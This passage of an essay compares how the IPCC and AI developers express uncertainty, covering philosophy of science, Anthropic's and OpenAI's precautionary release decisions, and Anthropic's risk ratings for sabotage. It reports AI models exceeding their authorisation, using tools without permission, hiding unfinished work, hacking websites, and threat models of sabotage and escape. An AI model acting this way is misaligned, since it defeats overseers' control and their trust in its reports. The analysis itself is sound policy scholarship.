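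These experiments measured whether members of the public understood the panel's terms as intended. They did not test government officials, who may know the definitions better, or check whether anyone made better decisions. Even with its range printed beside it, "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1%, which is too coarse for rare disasters. Evaluators A and B in the invented release decision could both have used the term, although their estimates led to opposite decisions. AI developers who rate risks in words face the same difficulty.

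### Who decides how sure is sure enough

Somebody also has to choose the word, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do that without deciding what matters to other people. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner considered that decision a value judgement because how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. You would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a machine stamps belt buckles correctly.

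Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey argued that a scientist can't know every way people will use a result. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe, but the harm from a mistake would differ. Because a single verdict of "safe" can't suit both, it is more useful to give them a probability and let each apply their own standard. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about it.

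Rougier and Crucifix's risk manager relies on Jeffrey's division of labour, in which she supplies the stakes and the expert supplies the probability. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), defends a broader version of this division and uses the IPCC's guidance to show that it can work. Scientists who are unsure of a claim can weaken it until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can give a range for warming instead of claiming that it will be 3°C, call an outcome likely, or say only that it is possible. They then don't have to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the stronger claim, so the consequences of being wrong about it need not affect what they report.

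Katie Steele had raised a problem for this defence in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). Scientists who advise governments have to convert their beliefs into whatever form the advice takes, and the IPCC's scales are much coarser than those beliefs. Suppose a scientist thinks that the probability of a severe drought is somewhere between 60% and 70%. She may cause a false alarm if she writes "likely", or give too weak a warning if she writes "more likely than not". Her beliefs don't settle the choice, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

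Betz's approach suggests using the weaker term, because it is correct in either case. But scientists who always choose the weaker term will give too little warning more often than too much, and that matters to people facing the drought. The IPCC acknowledges in its chapter that researchers' choices of method can make false alarms or missed warnings more common, and that these choices may reflect social values.

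Steele's argument is stronger against the IPCC's words than against Jeffrey's probabilities. The scientist in the example could avoid rounding by writing "60 to 70%", the format preferred in the guidance. Values would still influence which questions scientists study and which methods they use, but the person deciding about the drought would learn what the scientist believes and could apply her own standard to it.

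### Why confidence might need its own scale

Rougier and Crucifix would put all of an expert's doubts into one probability. Bradley and colleagues think this loses something, and give the example of two coins. You know nothing about the first, but you have seen the second land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. If you had to give a probability of heads on the next toss, you would probably say one half for both coins, but it seems reasonable to prefer betting on the second. Standard decision theory can't account for that preference, because the two bets have the same probability and the same prize.

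They argue that the IPCC's confidence scale records the difference, and they show how a planner could use the scale with a decision model by Brian Hill, one of the paper's authors. The planner starts with the range of probabilities that the experts find most plausible. The higher the stakes, the more she widens the range, so that she can be more confident it includes the right probability. She might accept a narrow range when deciding whether to risk a bus ride without a ticket, but would want a much wider one before approving a nuclear power station near a town.

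In 2013 the IPCC judged, with medium confidence, that climate sensitivity was "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, meaning a probability of at most 10%. The panel gave no figure for high confidence. To illustrate one, Bradley and colleagues used invented probability curves that fit the published findings and got a maximum of 20%.

Suppose a country can spend $1 billion on defences that would prevent an $8 billion loss if sensitivity exceeds 6°C. The defences are worth building if the probability of exceeding 6°C is above 12.5% ($1 billion ÷ $8 billion). A planner prepares for the worst case in the range. If she is satisfied with medium confidence, the worst case is a 10% probability, so she doesn't build. If she demands high confidence, it is 20%, so she builds. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, and her decision changes only because she demands more confidence.

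That demand depends on the stakes and on how cautious she is, so Bradley and colleagues think it should come from her and the people she represents. The IPCC currently makes the choice for her by publishing each finding at a single level of confidence. It could report the same finding as "likely" with medium confidence or "more likely than not" with high confidence, and its guidance includes no advice on which to prefer. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting some findings at more than one level and asking policymakers in advance which levels they need.

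Their proposal would give a planner more information, but it is difficult to carry out. "High confidence" may not mean the same to a team studying rainfall as to a team studying ice, or to the planner who reads both, because confidence has no common scale like the 0 to 1 scale for probability. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote as an opponent, advises people who lack firm probabilities to do their best with rough ones and stick to expected values. The planner in the example would then need a single probability. If the experts put the chance of exceeding 6°C at 8%, she would not build, and their limited knowledge would give her no separate reason for caution.

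### When a probability is not good enough to use

An expert may have a probability and still not want anyone to rely on it. In *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, Smith and Stern (2011) call a probability "decision-relevant" if it is robust, meaning that the person who holds it, or the decision-maker, does not expect it to change much. They accept that a subjective probability may be the best one available, but think it can still be too flimsy to guide climate policy. On this view, an expert who turns down the bet that Rougier and Crucifix suggest offering might be refusing only because she knows her probability is flimsy, which is a sensible reason.

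Smith and Stern do not conclude that governments should wait. If you drop a coffee cup from a great height onto a hard floor, you know it will shatter even though you can't predict the number of pieces. Scientists can likewise know that 6°C of warming would be disastrous without being able to describe the damage in detail. When scientists can't defend an exact probability, Smith and Stern suggest asking whether it is below some limit, such as 0.5%. The answer is often all a decision-maker needs. If she would act at any probability above 0.5%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 3% or 8%. The question helps less if the experts' estimates fall on both sides of her limit.

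The economist Charles Manski also objects to precision that the evidence can't support. His paper *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for researchers' firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. The paper compares two American reports from 2025. In the first, written for the Department of Energy, five scientists known for disputing mainstream views warned that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. In the second, published by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, sixteen researchers concluded that emissions endanger Americans' health and welfare. The second report did not discuss what cutting emissions would cost and barely mentioned the first. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes".

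Where no subjective probability is credible, Manski favours minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. The planner lists the possibilities, works out the furthest each policy could fall short of the best choice under any of them, and picks the policy with the smallest such shortfall. The rule works well only if her list is sound, because it gives a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a plausible one.

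Manski also criticises the National Academies for discussing damage and uncertainty almost entirely in words, which gives a regulator no way to compare policies. The IPCC's ranges are more useful. According to the Department of Energy's report, aggressive emissions cuts become more urgent if climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. If the chances outside the IPCC's 2021 ranges divide evenly between high and low values, there is a 17% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4°C and a 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C, so the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C must lie between 5% and 17%. A government can use that range even though nobody has given it an exact probability.

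Manski's paper is too even-handed when it cites the American Meteorological Society's statement that those who study the evidence "overwhelmingly agree" as an example of unjustified certainty. Agreement can come from habit or pressure, but it is a good reason for confidence when scientists reach the same conclusion from different kinds of evidence. The IPCC rightly counts such agreement as grounds for higher confidence on its scale.

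### How the panel's practice bears on the five premises

The IPCC largely accepts that decisions depend on total uncertainty. In its guidance, it asks authors to consider every plausible source of uncertainty and to report on the extremes, where the worst damage may lie. But its findings often split that uncertainty into a likelihood and a level of confidence, which the reader can't recombine. The panel also assigns no probabilities to its emissions scenarios. Rougier and Crucifix would not object, because in their own table they treat scenarios as conditions the policymaker has chosen.

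The panel does not assume that only a personal probability can express total uncertainty. It gives probabilities where its authors think they can defend them and otherwise describes the evidence. This shows that scientists can advise governments without always giving a probability, but not that such advice is as useful as advice that does. A planner who wants to know how much to worry about a climate sensitivity above 5°C has reason to doubt that it is.

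The panel compromises on whether someone must be accountable for the judgement. Its reports name their authors, and the traceable accounts let a planner follow the reasoning and find the weak points. But if she asks one author for a personal probability, she can't expect the panel to endorse the answer.

The guidance gives some support to careful elicitation. It advises recording individual views before a discussion, which addresses a real weakness of groups, but it makes formal elicitation optional. Mastrandrea and colleagues do not test whether either practice makes the final judgements more accurate.

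The panel's practice least supports the premise that the decision-maker chooses and checks the expert in a way that rewards accuracy. A planner in one city doesn't choose the IPCC's authors. Hundreds of experts and governments comment on the drafts and can catch claims that the evidence doesn't support, but they can't check a range for 2100 against events any sooner than the risk manager's auditor could. According to research that the IPCC chapter cites, lay readers often take a wide range as a sign that scientists lack knowledge, so they may trust a panel that is honest about its uncertainty less than one that isn't.

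## AI release decisions that test results did not settle

The IPCC defines the terms it uses to report uncertainty. AI developers have no such shared vocabulary and explain some of their most important decisions in everyday phrases. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stricter safeguards without knowing whether it needed them. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need, and OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence. Neither company gave a probability when explaining its decision.

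### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. The company sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels and had released all its earlier models under the second level, ASL-2. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added filters on users' requests, monitoring for people who got around them, and more than 100 security controls to stop skilled criminal groups from stealing the model.

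Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company explained at the time that it also required them if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. A rule-out test can show that a model falls short of a threshold, because a model that does badly enough on it probably lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it requires much harder tasks and usually a trial with human volunteers, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

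Anthropic ran one uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

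In its analysis of the threat, Anthropic had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of "significant additional risk" at 5 times. Opus 4's result was below the limit, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was sensible, because such a small trial settles very little. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the internet group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, and the Opus 4 group had still scored 63%, the uplift would have been exactly at the limit of 2.8 (63 ÷ 22.5). The uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), but only if both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions.

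The trial could not have produced an uplift of 5, the upper mark. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also accepted a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as reaching the upper mark. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have produced it either, because the difference could be 0.75 at most.

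The trial may also have made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was. Every participant made critical mistakes, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic acknowledged this but kept a similar threshold to be conservative.

The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
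|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts allowed | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching it |
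| Evading the checks on DNA orders | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, already beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test could no longer rule anything out. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

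The thresholds alone also did not determine how Anthropic treated its two new models. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, which called for further evaluation under the company's own scheme, but Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it. The model's smaller uplift supports that decision, as does Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic cleared a model that had missed some rule-out thresholds and declined to clear one that was within the limit in the uplift trial, so someone had to weigh the results against each other.

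Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The system card attributes the decision to "we" and describes it as "precautionary", because the tests "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

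Anthropic had something closer to a probability. It wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". It published the test scores behind the decision but not the model's estimates, which would have been more useful to anyone trying to judge the danger.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and work with files in a user's online accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. A model met the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and had "chosen to take a precautionary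 approach". This document, too, attributes the decision to "we".

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in biology, but *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), a review on the site AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as previous models such as o3. So the scores alone can't explain the new classification. OpenAI said it was a precaution, which is compatible with several explanations. The company may have been worried about the tools it had added or about evidence that had built up over several models, or it may simply have had the safeguards ready.

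OpenAI also explained why its scores were hard to interpret. It had tested versions of the model trained not to refuse, and had tried different prompts and supporting software, but it still regarded the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Browsing could inflate the scores, because the model could find answers online instead of working them out. It's not obvious how much that matters for misuse. A correct answer is useful to a novice wherever the model got it, though the novice might have found the same page without help. OpenAI also warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow on small sets of questions, because they reflect how much the model varies between attempts at the same question but not how much the questions vary in difficulty.

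Fortune (2025) quoted one OpenAI employee who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. These included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and flagging possible misuse for experts to review. The employee's position is coherent, because someone can doubt that harm will happen and still find the chance too high to ignore. But the quoted statement does not include an estimate of that chance.

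*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. The month after the decision, OpenAI gave almost word for word the same explanation when it released GPT-5. A reader of both explanations would know that OpenAI had doubts about both models, but not whether it was more worried about GPT-5.

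### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe enough without them, instead of waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. This standard suits capability tests because they can easily miss an ability that the model has.

The rule implies a level of doubt at which Anthropic acts, even if nobody has written it down as a number. No test removes all doubt, so "ruled out" has to mean that the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore. Anthropic accepted some chance of being wrong when it ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, and judged that chance too high when it declined to do so for Opus 4. Its thresholds of 2.8 times and 50% partly determine how much doubt it accepts, and its judgement that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 determines the rest.

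The break-even rule can show when this is good enough. In an invented example, releasing a model is again worth $100 million and the harm would cost $1 trillion. Suppose that a model above the capability threshold, released with ordinary protections, has a 0.1% chance of bringing about the harm. The expected loss is then $1 billion. A model below the threshold adds no risk. Stricter safeguards cost $10 million and halve the danger. If *q* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the expected values in millions of dollars are:

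- release with ordinary protections: 100 − 1,000*q*
- release with stricter safeguards: 90 − 500*q*
- no release: 0

Stricter safeguards are worth their cost once *q* is above 2%. Above 18%, the company should not release the model at all.

"Cannot rule out" works well for the first choice. The safeguards are a small burden compared with the loss they might prevent, so a small doubt justifies them and nobody needs to know its exact size. The burden seems to have been fairly light for Opus 4. Anthropic expected the filters to need only "moderate" extra computing and to block a legitimate question occasionally. It could relax the safeguards later if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also begun to prepare ASL-3 while its most recent model still didn't need it.

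The phrase is much less helpful for the second choice. An evaluator who can't rule out the danger might put *q* at 5% or at 50%. Releasing the model with stricter safeguards has an expected value of $65 million at 5% and an expected loss of $160 million at 50%. The evaluator would use the same words in both cases, but the company's leaders would need to know which probability the evaluator had in mind.

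The example assumes that safeguards remove half the danger. If they removed 95%, releasing with safeguards would be better than not releasing, even if the model were certainly above the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI may have seen their decisions in roughly this way. But the company then has to be confident that its safeguards remove 95% of the danger, and saying it "cannot rule out" that the model is above the threshold gives no information about that.

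The rule also becomes harder to follow as models improve. Once models pass all the rule-out tests, the developer needs harder tests to clear any new one. At the ASL-3 threshold, failing to clear a model only means giving it the stricter safeguards. But at a higher threshold, the necessary safeguards might not exist yet, and a company that took the rule literally would have to hold back every model it had the slightest doubt about. It would be tempted to redefine "ruled out" instead. Stating the acceptable level of doubt in advance would at least make such a change visible.

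### What a probability would have added in 2025

A probability estimate would likely not have changed either decision. In the example, safeguards were worth adding unless evaluators were at least 98% sure that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone with Anthropic's results could have been that sure.

A probability of harm would also have helped with related decisions. Anthropic's leaders could have used one to check whether their doubt about Opus 4 was small enough to release it at all, and whether their doubt about Sonnet 4 was small enough to leave it under ASL-2. Anthropic had also said that it might later remove the safeguards from Opus 4, and a probability would have given it a baseline for new evidence. OpenAI could have shown whether it considered GPT-5 more dangerous than ChatGPT agent.

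The developers could reasonably reply that any probability of harm would have depended on how much help with a written plan would also help in a real attack, and Anthropic was still funding longer studies of that question. Evaluators might have disagreed by a factor of ten or more, and journalists would have quoted the number without the caveats. Smith and Stern's advice to ask only whether a probability is above some limit supports the developers, because both companies knew enough to answer that question.

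This reply is a stronger argument against publishing a probability than against giving one to decision-makers. An evaluator can tell a chief executive, "I'd say 20%, but I could easily be persuaded of 5% or 50%," and explain why. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators may have had such conversations. The companies' published explanations include the conclusion and some of the evidence for it, but not anyone's estimate of the probability of harm.

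The two decisions support part of the first premise, that a decision depends on total uncertainty. Both companies acted on their doubts about the tests as well as the scores, as Rougier and Crucifix would want. But those doubts were about only one step, inferring the model's real abilities from the test results. "Cannot rule out" does not cover later steps, such as estimating how many people would try to misuse the model.

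The second premise is that only a personal probability can express total uncertainty. If this means that nobody can act sensibly on uncertainty without stating a probability, Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions count against it. Both companies could act sensibly without one because one of their options had few drawbacks and protected them against the worst case. The premise is more plausible where no such option exists.

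### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

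*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the reasons for the cancellation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception", trying to hide what it had or hadn't done.

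The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra was different in kind from that of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what a model could help a malicious person do. The worry about Astra was what it would do of its own accord while working for an ordinary user. Evaluators can measure such behaviour as a rate by giving a model many tasks and counting how often it misbehaves.

OpenAI had published one such rate for the previous model. After OpenAI's agents acted against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Gangwar's account of the halt includes neither a comparable figure for GPT-6.1 Astra nor the amount of deception OpenAI's "bar" would have allowed.

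Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, pointed out that the information released so far "does not tell us how likely this particular model ...". His comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments from researchers. He still thought that OpenAI was right to halt the rollout. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, and he saw no reason to hold AI agents to a lower standard. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, also welcomed the halt, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached its decision.

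The comparison with brakes is a good argument for holding back a model with a known fault. It helps less in deciding how large a fault to tolerate, because every agent will sometimes misunderstand its instructions. People also know what happens when brakes fail, but they don't know how often an agent that hides a skipped step goes on to cause serious damage.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that a model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000 and that users give it 100 million tasks a week. That makes 10,000 incidents a week. If one incident in a thousand leads to a serious loss, there will be about ten serious losses a week. If one in ten million does, there will be about one every 19 years. Testing can supply the rate of incidents, provided the tests resemble real use, but for an unreleased model, the share of incidents that lead to serious loss has to come largely from someone's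 judgement. Measured frequencies can therefore supply more of the answer here than they could for a biological attack, but the second premise still has some force, because nobody has measured the rate that matters most to the decision.

OpenAI could reply that it had no need to estimate the harm, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a better model than GPT-6.1 Astra. It published the system card for GPT-6.2, which includes a section on deception, on 17 November, only seven weeks after the halt. If waiting costs $10 million instead of the full $100 million, the break-even probability of a trillion-dollar harm falls from 0.01% to 0.001%, so a smaller risk is enough to justify waiting.

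The halt may have been another precaution with little downside, but nobody could be sure of that in September, when OpenAI did not yet know whether the next model would do better. If it hadn't, each further delay would have been harder to justify, and the company would have had to decide how much danger to accept. A stated probability of serious harm from GPT-6.1 Astra would have given it a starting point for that decision. Outsiders could also have asked for the same figure for GPT-6.2 and seen whether the model had become safer or OpenAI had changed its standard for release.

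## Anthropic's risk ratings, from "very low" to "low"

When Anthropic explained its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave no overall view of how dangerous the model was. It now publishes such a view every few months in risk reports that cover all its models, including those only its staff use, and account for its safeguards. Each report sums up the risk of a particular kind of catastrophe in a few words, such as "very low". A verbal risk rating is much closer than a test score to what a decision-maker needs, but the reader still has to guess how large a risk it describes.

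### Four ratings in ten months

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was a practice run. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might alter the results so that a dangerous successor looks safe. This is a form of misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable. The team looked mainly at Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

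Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, uses almost the same wording, as does its first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. In April, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

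| Date | Main models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" |

The April wording shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic thought the risk had gone up, but not by enough to reach the next rating, so it had to add a comparison. Readers still couldn't tell whether the increase was 10% or tenfold.

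The published ratings also come too late to inform a release decision. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) draws largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, three months after Opus 4 came out, and Anthropic planned to publish its assessment of Opus 4.6 shortly after launching that model. The company's leaders may have seen drafts earlier, but everyone else learns the ratings when Anthropic is already taking the risk.

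### Numbers for the tests, words for the risk

Anthropic rated three other dangers in February. It called the risk from AI that automates scientific research "very low", and the risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

The report's summary gives no probability for any of these ratings. A footnote quantifies only how bad the outcome would be. The sabotage that most concerns Anthropic would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the blogger thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and so calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

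Anthropic is more exact about its tests. One measures how often a model can find the cause of difficult technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can compare those two scores, but they have no similar way to tell how far "low" is from a risk that Anthropic would consider too high.

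In February Anthropic nevertheless wrote that, with these risks in mind, its development and release of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Somebody at Anthropic must have had at least a rough probability in mind, or have thought the benefit large enough to outweigh any risk that the ratings could reasonably describe. In the same passage Anthropic calls all four risks "low", although it rates three of them "very low" in the table above that passage. It seems to use "low" to include "very low", much as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely". If so, a move from "very low" to "low" might mean only that the company has become less specific.

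### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic attributed the August change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For example, thezvi recounts that in Anthropic's own tests, models with unintended internet access hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain in general.

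This may look inconsistent, but doubt about an argument is a good reason to change a probability that relies on it. Suppose an evaluator has a set of arguments which, if they are sound, put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%. If they are unsound, she would put it at 1%. While she is 99% sure of the arguments, her overall probability is

(0.99 × 0.01%) + (0.01 × 1%) ≈ 0.02%.

Then models elsewhere do things that their developers had not expected, and she becomes only 95% sure. Her probability rises to

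(0.95 × 0.01%) + (0.05 × 1%) ≈ 0.06%.

It has tripled, although she still thinks the arguments are very probably right and has found no specific fault in them. The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust this kind of reasoning, even though The Next Web describes Anthropic's change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

Anthropic was therefore right to let its general doubts affect the rating, as Rougier and Crucifix ask experts to do. But the new rating does not show how much those doubts mattered. It could change from "very low" to "low" whether the estimated probability of harm rose from 0.02% to 0.06% or to 2%.

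Thezvi agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies "low", but is inclined to call the risk "medium". That might mean thezvi considers a catastrophe more likely than Anthropic does, or only that the two use the words differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepts in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk in that area was "low", but its probability could still differ from Anthropic's by a factor of a hundred.

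### How the August report divides the risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows more fully than earlier editions how the parts of the judgement are combined. It treats the risk from misalignment as the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place.

Anthropic lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, corrupting the training of future models, escaping the company's control and interfering with decisions in major governments. It argues separately that this list is sufficient and that the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is "low". It then divides the remaining risk into three types.

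Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, in which case it would affect a model's behaviour in many situations and should show up in testing. It may instead be context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances so narrow that testing could plausibly miss it.

For each type of misalignment, the expected harm is the product of three factors: the probability that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic supports the factors with a series of qualitative claims.

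| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm "low", covering this factor and the next | See previous column | "Likely" |

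Even without measurements, the formula shows which judgements matter most. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, and it gives no separate rating for how bad the harm would be. Nearly all the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that this type of misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist. Thezvi accepts the formula but slightly undersells it, calling it an accounting identity that is true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the parts.

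Four arguments support that claim. Anthropic's experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely", as does the alignment assessment, a set of tests of how a model tends to behave. Its experiments in deliberately training bad behaviour into models suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of how Anthropic trained its current models. Anthropic combines the four into an overall judgement of "very unlikely".

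Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these are not fully independent. They all rely on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are "unlikely" to be good at hiding what they do. If a model could hide its behaviour well, its good test results and the clean records of its predecessors would both be much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. With probabilities, it could have shown how much of the final risk comes from the chance that a model is good at hiding its behaviour, which readers can't work out from "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

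Verbal ratings can still be checked for consistency, as thezvi does. The overall risk from misalignment can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low". Anthropic's remark that its arguments probably still supported "very low" therefore looks like a mistake, unless it was again using "low" in the broad sense that includes "very low". If Anthropic had given a range of probabilities for engineered misalignment, readers would know which sense it meant.

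### Three factors, each "low"

When someone multiplies verbal ratings, the result can vary widely depending on how they interpret the words. As an invented example, suppose that an evaluator breaks a risk into the same three factors and rates each of them "low". One reader takes "low" to mean 1%, which for the harm factor means 1% of the worst catastrophe under consideration. Another takes it to mean 10%. Suppose also that the worst catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that releasing the model is worth $100 million.

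| Meaning of "low" | Product of the three factors | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One in a million | $1 million | Release |
| 10% | One in a thousand | $1 billion | Do not release |

Both readings are reasonable, and both readers did the arithmetic correctly. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten for each of the three words, so their final answers differ by a factor of a thousand. The break-even point in this example, one in ten thousand, lies between those answers.

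Borrowing another organisation's definitions would not solve the problem. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. The scale doesn't include "somewhat likely", but suppose it means that safeguards would prevent more than half the harm. Then the expected harm from unknown pervasive misalignment could be as much as 5% of a full catastrophe (10% × 50%). Anthropic can't have meant to call that "low". It presumably has much smaller probabilities in mind, but readers may not realise this if they go by their ordinary sense of the words, as the volunteers in Budescu's experiments did.

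### The February rating that assumed the filters were on

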